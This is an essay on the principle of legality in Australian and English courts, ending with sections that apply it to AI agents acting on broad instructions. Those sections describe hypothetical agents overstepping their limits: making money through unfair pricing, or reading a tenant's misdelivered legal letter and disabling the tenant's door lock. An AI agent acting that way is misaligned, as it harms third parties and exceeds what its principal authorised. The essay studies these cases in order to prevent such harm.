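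The dissenters thought this assumed what the government had to prove. Everyone agreed that Parliament wanted to compel some people to incriminate themselves, but the question was whether those people included anyone awaiting trial. The High Court had drawn a similar line in *Coco*, between listening to people and entering their premises. The limit makes sense only if judges carefully identify which right or principle Parliament set out to restrict. This may be harder when the protected interests are more abstract, because an Act can easily aim to restrict one part of the accusatorial system and leave the rest alone.

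So *Lee* made it easier to show that something qualifies for protection, but also made the protection easier to overcome. Meagher considers the majority judgments central to the High Court's later move away from the strict test in *Coco*.

### Lee v The Queen

The Lees returned to the High Court over a different set of examinations. In December 2009, before he was charged with these offences, Jason Lee had to give evidence to the Crime Commission under another state Act. The Rule of Law Institute of Australia's *Lee v The Queen* describes the power to question people in this way as unique to the Commission. A direction forbade publishing the evidence if that might prejudice a fair trial, but the Commission passed it to police and prosecutors before the trial.

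A jury convicted the Lees in March 2011. The New South Wales Court of Criminal Appeal accepted that the prosecution should not have received the transcripts, but upheld the convictions because it found no actual unfairness at the trial. Legal Helpdesk Lawyers' *Lee v R; Lee v R [2014] HCA 20* (2014) reports that the High Court allowed the appeals and quashed the convictions in May 2014. The High Court held that giving the prosecution an accused person's compelled evidence about the charges was "a departure in a fundamental respect" from a proper criminal trial.

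The court did not have to decide whether general words in a statute authorised the release, because the Act already prohibited it. *Lee v The Queen* therefore does not apply the presumption, but it helps explain what the presumption protected in *X7*. If the companion principle only guarded against unfairness to the individual defendant, the convictions should have stood on the Court of Criminal Appeal's finding. The High Court treated the way the state had obtained its advantage as a serious defect in itself. The decision also limits the effect of the first *Lee* case, since a power to make suspects answer questions does not by itself entitle prosecutors to read the answers.

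### McHugh's doubts

The broad view in *X7* and *Lee* is hard to reconcile with what Justice McHugh had said a decade earlier in the High Court of Australia's decision in *Malika Holdings Pty Ltd v Stretton* (2001). A company had imported goods as duty-free, but Customs later decided that duty was payable and sued for it. The Customs Act let an owner who disputed a charge pay it under protest and then sue to recover it. Customs argued that this was the only way to challenge the charge, and that the company therefore could not defend itself by saying that it had never owed the duty.

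The company replied that a defendant can normally dispute every part of a claim, and that Parliament had not clearly removed this right. It won on another ground, but McHugh still questioned the presumption. He thought O'Connor's sentence had grouped together three things of unequal weight. It might still be improbable that Parliament would overthrow a fundamental principle, but it was no longer improbable that it would "infringe rights" or change the general system of law, because it did so in nearly every session.

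McHugh said that the presumption, as applied to rights and the general system of law, was fast becoming "an interpretative fiction", if it was not one already. He repeated the criticism in *Gifford v Strang Patrick Stevedoring* (2003), calling the presumption "inconsistent with modern experience". He also warned that something fundamental in one age or place may not be fundamental in another. Six High Court judges, including McHugh, had similarly said in *Bropho* that the presumption might disappear if people stopped regarding a right as fundamental.

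Lim (2013), in *The Normativity of the Principle of Legality*, considers McHugh's criticism of the rule the most forceful in Australia, and thinks nobody could seriously doubt that it is correct. When O'Connor quoted *Maxwell* in 1908, judge-made law still governed much of commercial and social life, and statutes displaced it less often. By the 1970s, Parliament might decide to regulate any area.

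Hayne and Bell revived the phrase "general system of law", which McHugh wanted to abandon, but perhaps not in the sense that worried him. Lim points out that they called the accusatorial system "a defining characteristic" of criminal justice and that Kiefel called the companion principle fundamental. A customs procedure is also part of the general system of law, but nothing in *X7* suggests that Parliament needs unmistakable language to alter one.

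McHugh's warning about changing times can also support the result in *X7*. If rights can become less important over time, other practices can become more important, as the burden of proof did between the nineteenth century and 1935. Judges then have no stable test, because they cannot rely on age alone and must decide when a practice has become important enough to count as fundamental.

### Lim's two justifications

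Gageler and Keane said that judges should not extend the principle of legality beyond its rationale. Lim argues that the principle has two rationales, and that each produces a different list of fundamental rights.

The first version is a prediction about what Parliament meant. Legislatures value certain rights so highly that they would not remove them by accident or in vague words, so a judge who finds only general words can safely assume that the right survives. McHugh's criticism does not defeat this version as long as it covers only rights that legislatures do value, and the word "fundamental" is needed to limit the prediction to those rights and keep it accurate.

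Lim's other rationale is that the principle improves the political process. In *Coco*, the High Court thought insisting on clear words would make legislators pay more attention to rights. Lord Hoffmann said in *Simms* that Parliament must face up to what it is doing and accept the political consequences. Neither argument depends on what Parliament actually meant. A judge who suspects that ministers fully intended to remove a right could still make them say so openly. Chief Justice Gleeson similarly described the presumption in *Al-Kateb* as "not a factual prediction" but the expression of a legal value.

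Gageler and Keane thought that *Coco* and *Simms* reflected the same rationale as *Potter v Minahan*. Lim disagrees, because inferring what legislators meant, as in *Potter*, is different from trying to make them behave better, as in *Coco* and *Simms*. He also distinguishes the aim in *Coco*, which is to make legislators think about rights, from the aim in *Simms*, which is to make Parliament answer to voters for the words it enacts. In *Saeed*, the visa case, official explanations of the bill made it very clear that the government wanted to exclude the common law rules of fairness. Those documents were good evidence that legislators had thought about rights, but they count for less if the aim is the one in *Simms*. The High Court's refusal to rely on them therefore fits *Simms* better.

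Lim thinks that if the principle exists to improve politics, judges should look for "vulnerable" rights instead of fundamental ones. These are rights that ordinary politics is likely to neglect, perhaps because the people who hold them are few and unpopular. They also include rights that keep the political process working, such as freedom of speech, because a government may be tempted to restrict its critics.

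This may explain why two chief justices disagreed about the word "fundamental". Spigelman, of New South Wales, said that it "has work to do", while French suggested that it might be better to discard the word. Lim argues that judges need it if they are predicting what Parliament meant, but not if they want to improve the political process.

### Three examples

Someone in X7's position passes both tests. Judges have repeatedly called the companion principle fundamental, and Parliament has usually used express words to change it. It is therefore reasonable to predict that general words do not change it, though what Parliament repealed in 2001 makes that prediction less than certain. The political argument is stronger, because people charged with drug conspiracies have few defenders in Parliament and politicians can win votes by being tough on them.

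The importer in *Malika* probably fails both. Parliament changes tax collection procedures so often that nobody could confidently predict that it would preserve an importer's usual defences. Lim also sees little reason to think that ordinary politics neglects taxpayers in revenue disputes. The importer might do better by framing its claim as one about access to the courts, so the result can depend heavily on how a lawyer describes the right.

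Mrs Buck, the injured worker in *Buck v Comcare*, was trying to keep her statutory compensation. Parliament regularly revises schemes of this kind, so her right would probably fail the first test. Lim thinks it can pass the second, because people who depend on government benefits are often poor and have little political influence. He sees no reason why a vulnerable right has to come from the common law.

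Her case is the only one of the three in which the tests seem to disagree, and even here the second test is not easy to apply. Lim uses that test to explain *Electrolux* (2004), in which a majority of the High Court did not use the presumption to protect rights to sue over industrial action. He says unions and employers are both well organised, so the political process can usually be relied on to balance their interests. Injured employees may also have union support, so the same reasoning could apply to them.

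### Objections to Lim's test

The second justification lets judges give a statute a meaning that Parliament did not intend. Lim does not think the common defence, that Parliament can always amend the Act, works well in Australia, because both houses must agree and different parties often control them. In 2011 the High Court held that the Migration Act did not allow the Labor government to send asylum seekers to Malaysia. Labor wanted to change the law, but the opposition preferred its own plan for offshore processing and the Greens wanted to process claims in Australia, so neither had much reason to help. Both main parties had previously understood the Act to allow either offshore plan.

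Lim would limit the presumption to cases in which politics works badly, so that judges correct a weakness in democracy instead of replacing its decisions with their own. Judges would then have to decide which groups have enough political influence, a subject on which they have no special expertise. The test could also remove some old protections. For example, a large landowner with good lobbyists might lose the presumption's protection because the right to property, though fundamental, would not be vulnerable in that case.

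The first test has its own difficulty, because it is hard to tell what legislatures value. In *Australian Crime Commission v Stoddart* (2011), the Commission argued that "fundamental" should mean well established, and that a supposed privilege against incriminating one's spouse was too doubtful to qualify. Three judges tentatively agreed that the right must be one that courts clearly recognise. Justice Heydon thought that a right does not become fundamental merely because cases call it that. Lim, who acted for the Commission, favours the established-rights approach for anyone who accepts the first justification. He says the alternative is to leave the list to each judge's idea of what matters.

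Chen does not accept that the newer justification has replaced the older one. If Parliament legislates with the presumption in mind, its failure to use clear words is still evidence of what it meant, which answers part of McHugh's criticism.

Lim admits his approach may give legislators little warning, because the same right can be vulnerable in one setting and not in another. He expects such surprises to be rare and thinks judges should protect a vulnerable right anyway. But if the principle's purpose is to make Parliament confront what it is doing, legislators need to know beforehand which rights they have to mention.

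## England: how established a right must be

In 2025 the UK Supreme Court had to decide whether a local councillor's vote is a fundamental right. The court took a much stricter view of what can trigger the principle of legality than the Australian judgments in *X7* and *Lee*.

### A councillor's vote

A developer wanted to turn the Old Truman Brewery, a disused brewery in Spitalfields, east London, into offices, shops and restaurants. Five members of the local council's development committee considered the plan in April 2021, but put off the decision so that officials could negotiate better terms for local traders. Only three members came to the September meeting, all of whom had been there in April, and they approved the plan by two votes to one.

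Under the council's standing orders (its internal rules of procedure), nobody who had missed the first meeting could vote at the second. The Spitalfields Historic Building Trust, which opposed the development, argued that this rule was unlawful. The chair had voted against the plan and had a casting vote to break ties, so one more vote against it could have defeated it.

The Local Government Act 1972 lets a council make standing orders "for the regulation of their proceedings and business". The Trust argued that these general words could not authorise a rule against voting, because a councillor who cannot vote cannot represent the people who elected them. Parliament had used express words when it wanted to stop councillors from voting, for example on matters in which they had a financial interest.

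In *R (on the application of The Spitalfields Historic Building Trust)* (2025), Lord Sales, with the agreement of the other four judges, rejected the argument and gave the words their ordinary meaning. A council makes decisions by voting, so a power to regulate its proceedings includes a power to regulate who votes. He accepted that the vote was important enough for judges to apply heightened scrutiny to any standing order that limits it. But he held that the principle of legality did not apply, so the Act did not need to be any clearer.

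Heightened scrutiny can still help a councillor. In *Armstrong-Braun* (2001), a council had stopped its members from putting unseconded motions on the agenda. The Court of Appeal held that the 1972 Act allowed such rules, but quashed this one because the council had treated it as a matter of convenience and not considered the possible damage to local democracy. The Trust could not win this way because it had conceded that the council had acted rationally if it had the power. Sales thought the rule in the Trust's case made sense anyway, because members of the public who had spoken at the April meeting might have thought it a charade if councillors who had not heard them made the decision.

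Sales gave several reasons why the vote was not fundamental, some more convincing than others. He said the vote was not "an established right recognised by the common law outside the statutory regime". That is hard to reconcile with his own account of the vote's history, in which the common law already recognised the votes of a corporation's members before Parliament reformed town government in 1835. He also said the vote had always had limits, since a councillor who is biased or has a personal interest may not vote. But a right can have limits and still be fundamental. Legal professional privilege, for example, does not cover a client's plans for a crime.

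His best reason was that councillors vote on other people's behalf. In *Armstrong-Braun*, Lord Justice Sedley had said that any rights involved were "those of the people of the county". Residents need a council that can make valid decisions, and they may be better off if only councillors who have heard the arguments can vote. By contrast, an occupier who wants to keep the police out, as in *Coco*, is protecting their own interest.

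This might not have been enough in Australia, where Justices Gageler and Keane extended the principle to "systemic values", which could easily include local democracy. Sales replied that the 1972 Act's own scheme already provided for democracy, and that heightened scrutiny protected it further.

A judge in Northern Ireland had been more willing to protect councillors' votes. In *Hartlands* (2021), a council had barred members from voting on a planning application if they missed the public hearing, relying on a power to set "procedures" for the hearing. Mr Justice Scoffield held that the power did not extend that far, and said one would generally expect a statute to state clearly when a councillor could not vote. Sales thought the result might be right because the power was narrower than the one in *Spitalfields*, but he did not endorse the general statement.

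### Lightfoot and marginal claims

Sales supported his narrow view of the principle with a passage from *Lightfoot*, which Lord Hodge had also quoted in *R (O)*. In *Lightfoot*, Mr Justice Laws ruled against a debtor who could not afford the deposit for her own bankruptcy, although he had ruled for John Witham the year before. He warned that if judges gave "more marginal claims of right" the same rigorous protection as fundamental rights, they would "impermissibly confine the powers of the elected legislature".

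Witham and Lightfoot were both too poor to pay what the court required. Their cases may have been decided differently because Witham wanted a judge to decide a dispute, whereas Lightfoot wanted to use a scheme that Parliament had created for people in debt.

The Court of Appeal upheld Laws's decision in July 1999. According to The Independent's *Case Summaries*, it held that the deposit did not bar Lightfoot from her constitutional right of access to the court. Laws had put it slightly differently, saying that she had no constitutional right to petition for her own bankruptcy. A court can keep the list of fundamental rights short by refusing to add a new right, or by giving an old one a narrow scope.

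Another part of *Lightfoot* is less helpful to Sales, because it sounds more like a sliding scale than a threshold. The case digest *Regina v Lord Chancellor ex parte Lightfoot* records that the more fundamental a right is, the less likely Parliament is to have authorised its impairment, and the surer a court must be that Parliament meant to do so.

Even a narrow principle can protect some rights that depend on legislation. In *N3 v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025), decided a month before *Spitalfields*, the UK Supreme Court applied the principle to British citizenship, although legislation determines who is a citizen. According to the court's summary, citizenship is a fundamental status at common law and gives a person a common law right to live in the country. Sales thought a councillor's vote had no comparable basis outside the Act.

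### Lord Sales's four conditions

Mark Elliott, a professor of public law at Cambridge, criticised the judgment two days later in *The principle of legality and heightened-scrutiny rationality review*, a post on his blog, Public Law for Everyone. Sales, who was about to become the court's deputy president, replied in a lecture to judges that November. *Anxious Scrutiny and the Principle of Legality* (Sales 2025) sets out a fuller theory of when the principle applies.

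He starts from the premise that the principle is a tool for finding out what Parliament intended. When judges apply it, they give a statute a meaning other than its ordinary one, which in substance amends the statute. They have no authority to do this just because they think it would improve the statute. They can justify the new meaning only if Parliament can be taken to have expected it. The right must therefore be so well established that Parliament would have legislated with it in mind, even if nobody mentioned it.

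Sales concludes that four conditions should be met:

1. The case must closely involve a constitutional principle, which may be a fundamental right or another principle of constitutional importance.
2. The principle must be so clear that Parliament itself can be taken to recognise it. It must be plausible that Parliament passed the Act on the unspoken assumption that the principle would modify its words.
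3. Judges must identify the principle by reasonably objective criteria.
4. The modified meaning must be plausible, and judges must explain it in a way that respects Parliament's choice of words and the limits of their own authority.

Even if a claimant meets all four, Parliament can still override the principle with clear words.

The requirement that Parliament recognise the right excludes the most candidates. Legislators who vote for a bill on listening devices plausibly assume that the police cannot normally walk into people's houses. It is less plausible that those who passed the 1972 Act assumed that no standing order could ever affect a councillor's vote, since the law already stopped councillors from voting in many situations.

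History is one fairly objective way to identify a right. Singh describes a 2025 case, *Al-Hawsawi*, that he decided as president of the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about the intelligence services. The claimants argued that British agencies must not encourage torture, for example by supplying questions for a detainee when they know or should know that foreign interrogators are torturing people. The government relied on *Elgizouli*, the case about sending evidence for a trial that could end in execution. The tribunal distinguished that case because torture had been unlawful at common law for centuries and the death penalty had not.

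*Al-Hawsawi* concerned limits on how officials may use their powers, not the meaning of a statute. The same history would still be good evidence that freedom from torture is an established right. *Elgizouli*, by contrast, shows how hard it is to establish a right from recent changes in public values.

Sales also argues that the presumption should have one fixed strength, so that a right either modifies an Act's general words or has no effect on them. Heightened scrutiny can vary in strength because it tests the reasons of ministers and councils, which judges do routinely. The principle of legality limits what Parliament can achieve with the words it has chosen, so it needs a much stronger justification. He adds that Parliament usually writes bright-line rules. If an Act provides that an official may do something, it is rarely plausible that Parliament silently meant "only if a court finds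 it justified".

### Whether protection should vary

In December 2025 Elliott responded in *Taking the constitution seriously* (Public Law for Everyone). He agrees that some interests are not important enough to trigger the principle, and he had not claimed that a councillor's vote should trigger it. He objects that *Spitalfields* gives a right either no protection under the principle or a great deal. He thinks judges should ask how strong a presumption each right deserves.

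This would probably not have saved the Trust. Even if the judges had given councillors' votes some protection, a power to regulate a council's "proceedings" fairly clearly covers voting. In *Hartlands*, though, the council could only set "procedures" for a hearing. It was much less clear whether those covered the later vote, so a weak presumption could have decided the case.

Elliott finds support in Varuhas, who thinks English courts already apply a hierarchy of rights: "The more important the right, the more resilient to statutory displacement." In some contexts, perhaps including a complete bar on access to the courts, a necessary implication is not enough to override a right. Sales cites the same article, but as a warning against letting interpretation turn into a judgment about whether the government's action was justified.

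Elliott's main example is *R (Evans) v Attorney General* (2015). A journalist asked to see letters from Prince Charles to government ministers, and a tribunal ordered their release. The Attorney General then used a power in the Freedom of Information Act 2000 to override that decision. The leading judgment in the Supreme Court relied on the principles that ministers cannot set aside a court's decision and that courts can review what ministers do. It read the power so narrowly that Elliott describes the override as "largely nugatory". Lord Wilson, dissenting, thought this was rewriting the Act.

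*Evans* suggests that judges demand more clarity when a statute threatens something very basic, but it is not conclusive because the leading judgment lacked majority support. The result may also have depended on how serious the interference was rather than on a stronger presumption, since a minister who overrules a court interferes with its authority about as directly as possible. Sales is also partly arguing about what judges ought to do, so he could accept that *Evans* does not fit his theory and say that it went too far.

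Elliott is more persuasive about bright lines. In *Leech* and *Daly*, the cases about prisoners' legal papers, the judges read the statute as allowing only interference that the government could justify, a kind of reading that Sales considers rarely plausible. The statute was not a bright-line rule either, since it allowed the Home Secretary to make rules for "the regulation and management of prisons".

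Elliott also rejects the idea that judges who apply the principle are amending the statute. He argues that words do not have a complete legal meaning until someone interprets them, and that fundamental rights are part of the context for interpreting them. This describes *Coco* well, since few people would say that the High Court of Australia amended the statute by deciding that a power to authorise listening devices did not include a power to authorise trespass. It is less convincing for *Evans*, where Parliament plainly wanted ministers to have some power to override decisions about disclosure and the judges left them with almost none.

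A variable presumption would make bills harder to draft, because drafters would have to guess how important judges will consider a right, as well as whether the principle covers it. With a fixed presumption, they would know to use very clear words for every right on the list. But they would still have to guess which rights are on the list, and a small difference in importance could decide whether the principle protected a right strongly or not at all.

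### How judges can tell what Parliament accepts

In a 2019 article that Elliott quotes, Sales said a right must have a sufficient "level of acceptance among parliamentarians". He suggested that acceptance by senior civil servants and others might be evidence of this. Elliott asks how a court could determine whether parliamentarians accept a right. Judges do not survey politicians, and members of the same Parliament may disagree about a right or may never have thought about it.

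Elliott points out that *Moohan* makes it difficult to use statutes as evidence that Parliament accepts a right. Parliament's long record of extending the vote ought to be excellent evidence that its members accept a right to vote, yet the judges treated this legislation as a reason not to recognise one at common law. If statutes that provide for a right count against it, Elliott argues, judges must look elsewhere for Parliament's acceptance, and it is not clear where. They would then risk seeming to make things up, which Sales wants to avoid.

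Sales could reply that a right must meet two separate requirements. It must exist outside the statute, and Parliament must recognise it. The right to vote would fail the first because it has no independent basis in the common law, however firmly members of Parliament believe in it. That removes the contradiction, but the result is strange, because members owe their seats to the vote and it is hard to think of a right they are more likely to have in mind when they legislate.

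Elliott also thinks that excluding rights with a statutory origin is hard to reconcile with *Osborn*, the parole case. Lord Reed accepted in that case that common law rights and rights in legislation can influence each other. A right might therefore begin in a statute and become so important that the common law recognises it too.

Elliott also argues that Sales's theory could remove the presumption when people most need it. Suppose a government with a large majority has made clear that it wants to stop judges from reviewing official decisions, and Parliament passes an Act with vague words that might have this effect. On Sales's theory, a judge might have to conclude that Parliament no longer accepted judicial review as fundamental, and the presumption would no longer apply. Parliament has tried to exclude judicial review quite often, so Elliott wonders how it could ever have qualified as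 fundamental.

This objection is weaker if Parliament need only recognise a right, as Sales said in his lecture, and need not approve of it. A government that drafts an express clause to keep judges out presumably knows they could otherwise intervene. Hayne and Bell drew a similar inference in *X7* from Parliament's express changes to criminal procedure. But if "acceptance" means most members support the right, Elliott's objection is serious.

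*Morgan Grenfell* is harder for Sales to explain. Parliament wrote the tax provisions while *Parry-Jones* was still the leading authority, so it is unlikely to have assumed that a bank could withhold its legal advice from an inspector. The House of Lords protected the bank anyway. Sales could reply that Parliament legislates expecting the common law to develop. But then Parliament assumes only that judges will protect whatever they come to regard as fundamental, and its own view of the particular right matters very little.

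Sales said something similar in a speech in March 2025, the month of the *Spitalfields* judgment. He traced the principle partly to judges' view that Parliament ordinarily legislates in line with common law values. That is a much easier requirement to meet than showing what members of Parliament actually accept.

### French's view of the principle's purpose

Robert French, the former Chief Justice of Australia, argues in *The Principle of Legality and Legislative Intention* (2018) that judges often have to choose between possible meanings of a statute, and that the principle guides them towards the one that protects common law rights. In his view, legislative intention plays no real part in that choice, and judges refer to it afterwards to show that the choice was legitimate. He would therefore not ask what Parliament recognised.

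Like Justice McHugh, French thinks the old presumption about intention does not fit modern legislation. But he concludes that the principle should stand without any presumed intention to support it. Public Law for Everyone's *Ismailov v Foreign Secretary* (2026) quotes his description of the principle as a "judicial damage control mechanism". He thinks the principle is compatible with democracy because Parliament can still have the last word.

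On this view a right qualifies because it is important in the common law, whether or not legislators had it in mind. That fits *Morgan Grenfell* much better than Sales's theory does. It also lets the principle protect a right most politicians dislike, such as a suspected terrorist's access to the courts. Sales objected, in an article published alongside French's, that constitutional principle is not enough without legislative intention, because intention is central to a democratic constitution. If judges need not ask what Parliament meant, it is harder to see what would stop them from adding rights they favour. French can answer that the common law's past decisions restrain them, but judges can read those decisions in more than one way, as the argument over councillors' votes shows.

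### Property and the sanctioned nephew

Sales's lecture soon influenced a court. In May 2026 Mr Justice Saini decided the case of Sarvar Ismailov, the sanctioned nephew of Alisher Usmanov. Elliott describes Ismailov's complaint about an "accident of birth" as an argument under the principle of legality. But the judgment, *Sarvar Ismailov (No 2) V Secretary of State* (Saini 2026), shows that his lawyer, Hugo Keith KC, was not relying on that principle. Saini was unsure about this and sent the lawyers a note before the hearing, and Keith confirmed that by "legality" he meant legal certainty under the European Convention on Human Rights. Ismailov complained that nobody could predict which relatives the government would choose to sanction.

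Saini nevertheless discussed the presumption briefly "for completeness". He called Sales's lecture a helpful summary and also referred to Singh's. He said that only the Convention rights to private and family life and to property could engage the principle in this case. Even if it applied, he thought the legislation was too clear for it to help. Because nobody had argued the point, these remarks were not necessary to his decision and should carry little weight in later cases.

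Elliott finds the reference to Convention rights puzzling, because the Human Rights Act has its own rule for reading statutes compatibly with them. The principle of legality protects common law rights, and property is one of the oldest. He is right, since the Supreme Court had relied partly on property in *Ahmed*, which was also about frozen assets, and had called the peaceful enjoyment of property a fundamental right in the Manchester Ship Canal case. Saini's failure to consider the common law is easier to understand because neither side had asked him to, but he should not have said that only the Convention rights could count.

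Elliott also disputes that the legislation was clear. The Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018 required the regulations to cover people "associated with" someone involved in the relevant conduct, and allowed ministers to define what that meant. Parliament had therefore accepted that the government could sanction people for their associations, but it had not said that being someone's nephew was enough. Elliott thinks a court could have read this power as excluding relatives whose only connection to the person was biological.

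That argument deserved a fuller answer, but Ismailov might still have lost. Unlike the general power in *Ahmed*, the 2018 Act dealt specifically with sanctions on individuals and gave them a right to challenge their treatment in court, which answers one of Lord Hope's main concerns in that case. Ismailov's strongest point would have been that an asset freeze does great harm to someone whom nobody accuses of wrongdoing, so Parliament should have to say expressly that a family relationship is enough to justify one.

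Elliott also criticises Saini for treating the accounts by Sales and Singh as compatible. Singh describes a presumption that protects basic common law rights, without requiring evidence that Parliament recognises each one. But he also says that the principle leaves open what those rights are, so someone could accept his description and still think that Sales has found the right way to identify them. The two lectures conflict only if Singh's account means that recognition by the common law is always enough, which he does not quite say.

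The disagreement could matter more if Britain leaves the European Convention or repeals the Human Rights Act, as some leading parties propose, because people would then have to rely more on common law rights. Elliott fears that if courts follow Sales, people will find that the common law protects much less than they had hoped.

### Where the judges disagree

The main difference between Australia and England is how established a right or principle must be before the principle of legality protects it. Gageler and Keane would protect values that are neither long-standing nor enforceable as rights, while Sales requires an established fundamental right or legal principle. Both approaches can protect principles as well as individual rights, as *Evans* shows for England. An English court may still apply heightened scrutiny when a right is not established enough, which makes a short list of fundamental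 rights easier to defend.

Judges within each country also disagree about whether the principle depends on what Parliament intended. *In Defence of Legislative Intention* (Sales 2019) names Laws and Andrew Burrows among the English critics of legislative intention, and Hayne among the Australians. Laws wanted to replace the idea with a purpose that judges could find in the statute itself. Burrows has since joined the UK Supreme Court. He called legislative intention "an unhelpful fiction", according to *Lord Burrows on Legislative Intention, Statutory Purpose, and the 'Always Speaking' Principle* (Goldsworthy 2020).

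In Australia, Gageler and Keane still rely on the rationale in *Potter v Minahan*, while French would abandon that rationale. AUSPUBLAW's *The Principle of Legality as a Reflection of the Constitutional Relationship* (2018) takes a position in between, arguing that courts impute to Parliament an intention to respect rights, whatever its members thought. The principle then works as a "soft constraint" on legislative power.

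A judge who is sceptical about legislative intention does not necessarily favour a longer list of rights or stronger protection. Laws wrote the warning in *Lightfoot* that Sales now uses to keep the list short. French and Hayne are both sceptical about intention, but they took opposite sides in *X7* on whether the Act was clear enough.

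## Listing the third-party interests that AI agents should respect

An AI agent is a system that can plan and carry out a task with little supervision, using tools such as email or a web browser. Users often give agents general instructions, much as Parliament gives ministers general powers. Someone who tells an agent to sort out a problem rarely says whose interests it may harm.

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) imagines a user who tells an agent to "make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months", starting with $100,000. The user does not say which customers the agent may target or how it may sell to them. The agent might make part of the money through unfair pricing or by selling products that badly damage the environment.

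Kolt also quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who warned that a system pursuing a stated goal will often push to an extreme whatever the user forgot to mention. An agent can therefore do serious damage to a third party, meaning someone affected by its actions who did not instruct it, even if the user wishes that person no harm.

### Borrowing from agency law and legal interpretation

Kolt looks for answers in the law of agency, which governs people, such as lawyers, who act for others. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential American summary of that law, agents must interpret instructions reasonably in light of what the person they act for (the principal) wants. Sometimes they have to ask the principal. They may also do what is "necessary or incidental" to achieving the principal's objectives.

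These rules mostly protect the principal. A letting agent can be loyal to a landlord and still treat a tenant harshly. Kolt argues that AI agents should serve interests beyond their users' own, but leaves open whose interests those should be.

"Incidental" is also a much looser test than the one in *Coco*, since entering a building is plainly incidental to installing a listening device there. The principle of legality could therefore add to agency law a reason to read an instruction more narrowly when it threatens someone else's important interests. This is an inference from the cases, and no court has to accept it.

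*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on AI systems that follow legal rules or use legal methods. In one of its examples, a user asks a system to identify the people behind anonymous social media accounts. The system's standing instructions tell it to "respect privacy" without explaining what that means. The paper suggests that the system should interpret the phrase much as a judge would, by comparing similar cases and considering the instruction's purpose.

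The survey describes compliance with the law as a lower bound, because an agent can obey every law and still treat people badly. The law does not currently impose duties on AI systems themselves, and *Law-Following AI*, a 2025 article cited in the survey, proposes amending it to do so. The article's lead author, Cullen O'Keefe, also contributed to the survey. An advantage of following the law is that legislatures and courts keep it up to date. But laws differ between countries, so a designer must also decide whether an agent should follow the law where the user lives, where the developer is based, or where the people it affects are.

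### How much models disagree about a rule

Writing down an interest does not ensure that every system will protect it the same way. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) tested this with 56 rules adapted from the 2023 "constitution" that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. They asked five openly available models whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule.

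For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations tested. Two of the rules with the most disagreement required responses to recognise a right to universal equality and fair treatment, and to show a desire only for humanity's benefit. For each of these, the models disagreed in over 85 per cent of cases.

He and colleagues measured disagreement using entropy:

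D = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Here p(y) is the share of judges who answered y. If the only answers are yes and no, D is 0 when all judges agree and 1 when they split evenly. If one judge in twelve dissents, D is about 0.41.

In a second experiment, a single model judged each rule in twelve ways, based on methods that judges use to interpret statutes. One rule required the model to "respect everyone's privacy, independence, reputation, family, property rights, and rights of association", which closely resembles the Australian lists. The rule's average disagreement score across 5,000 conversations was 0.345. Another model then revised the rule to say that responses "must not infringe upon" those interests, and the score fell to 0.096. Most of the seven people who reviewed the revisions saw no substantial change in meaning.

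So a small change in wording can make a rule much more consistent. But judges can agree and still be wrong, and He and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee the result the rule's author intended. "Not infringe" may also require less than "respect". An agent that finds someone else's letter might avoid infringing their privacy by leaving it unopened, whereas respecting their interests could mean sending it on.

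They also tried telling the five models how to interpret the rules, for example narrowly or broadly. On the five rules that had caused the most disagreement, the models disagreed the most, or nearly the most, when they were given no such guidance. This offers some support for giving agents a presumption like the principle of legality, but only indirectly, because the models were judging chat responses rather than deciding what to do with a user's email or front door. They were also much weaker than the best models available now, so the exact figures may not carry over.

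### What Anthropic and OpenAI name

Anthropic has moved away from listing third-party interests. According to Fortune (2026), its 2023 constitution drew on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. That is why it had rules about privacy, reputation, property, and freedom of expression, assembly and religion. Kolt and colleagues note that the revised version no longer incorporates such legal texts.

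Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) generally favors good values and judgment over strict rules. Anthropic hopes Claude will usually understand a situation well enough to work out any rule the company might have written for it. Most of the document describes factors and priorities to weigh. It defines Claude's "principals" as Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Claude, and the end users. A tenant whose landlord uses Claude is none of these, so how well the tenant fares depends heavily on Claude's judgment.

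OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, relies more on ranked rules in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) aimed to prevent serious harm "to users or others". OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) reorganised the guidance around five values, including minimising harm and acting with care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that models should consider the foreseeable consequences of their actions and the circumstances of "those affected". These phrases cover third parties but do not specify which of their interests matter most.

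In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the old and new versions and explains that the highest, or "root", level of rules now puts more emphasis on not exposing private personal information or breaking applicable laws, and less on preventing physical harm. Only the Model Spec itself can contain root-level rules, and users cannot override them.

The rule about controlling side effects used to be at this level too. In October OpenAI moved it to the "user" level, where users can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regretted the change but also reported a view that it makes no practical difference, because users could already do much the same.

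These levels resemble the legal rules. A root-level rule is like a right in a written constitution, which ordinary legislation cannot remove. A user-level rule is like a right protected by the principle of legality, since it gives way only to clear words. Guidelines rank below both, and context can displace them without an explicit instruction, which makes them rather like the weaker presumption that Varuhas describes for ordinary common law rules. Whether or not OpenAI had this comparison in mind, it shows that a designer has to decide which interests to include and how strongly to protect each one.

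### The letter and the door key

Suppose a tenant is withholding £900 in rent because the boiler has been broken for a month. The landlord tells an AI agent to settle the dispute quickly. The agent can read the landlord's scanned post and control the electronic lock on the flat.

The agent finds a letter from the tenant's lawyer to the tenant, which was delivered to the landlord by mistake. The agent could read the letter, which probably states the lowest offer the tenant should accept, or it could disable the tenant's key until the tenant pays. Either step might end the dispute within days, and the landlord has not mentioned either one.

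Courts developed the principle of legality for statutes, so the legal cases apply here only by analogy, but the question in *Coco* is a good place to start. "Settle quickly" could cover both steps on its broadest reading, but neither is necessary, because the agent can book a repair, offer to reduce the rent or suggest a mediator. The word "quickly" shows that the landlord cares about speed. Like "expedient" in *Ahmed*, the frozen assets case, it gives no sign that anyone considered what the other person would lose. The agent should therefore read the instruction as covering neither step.

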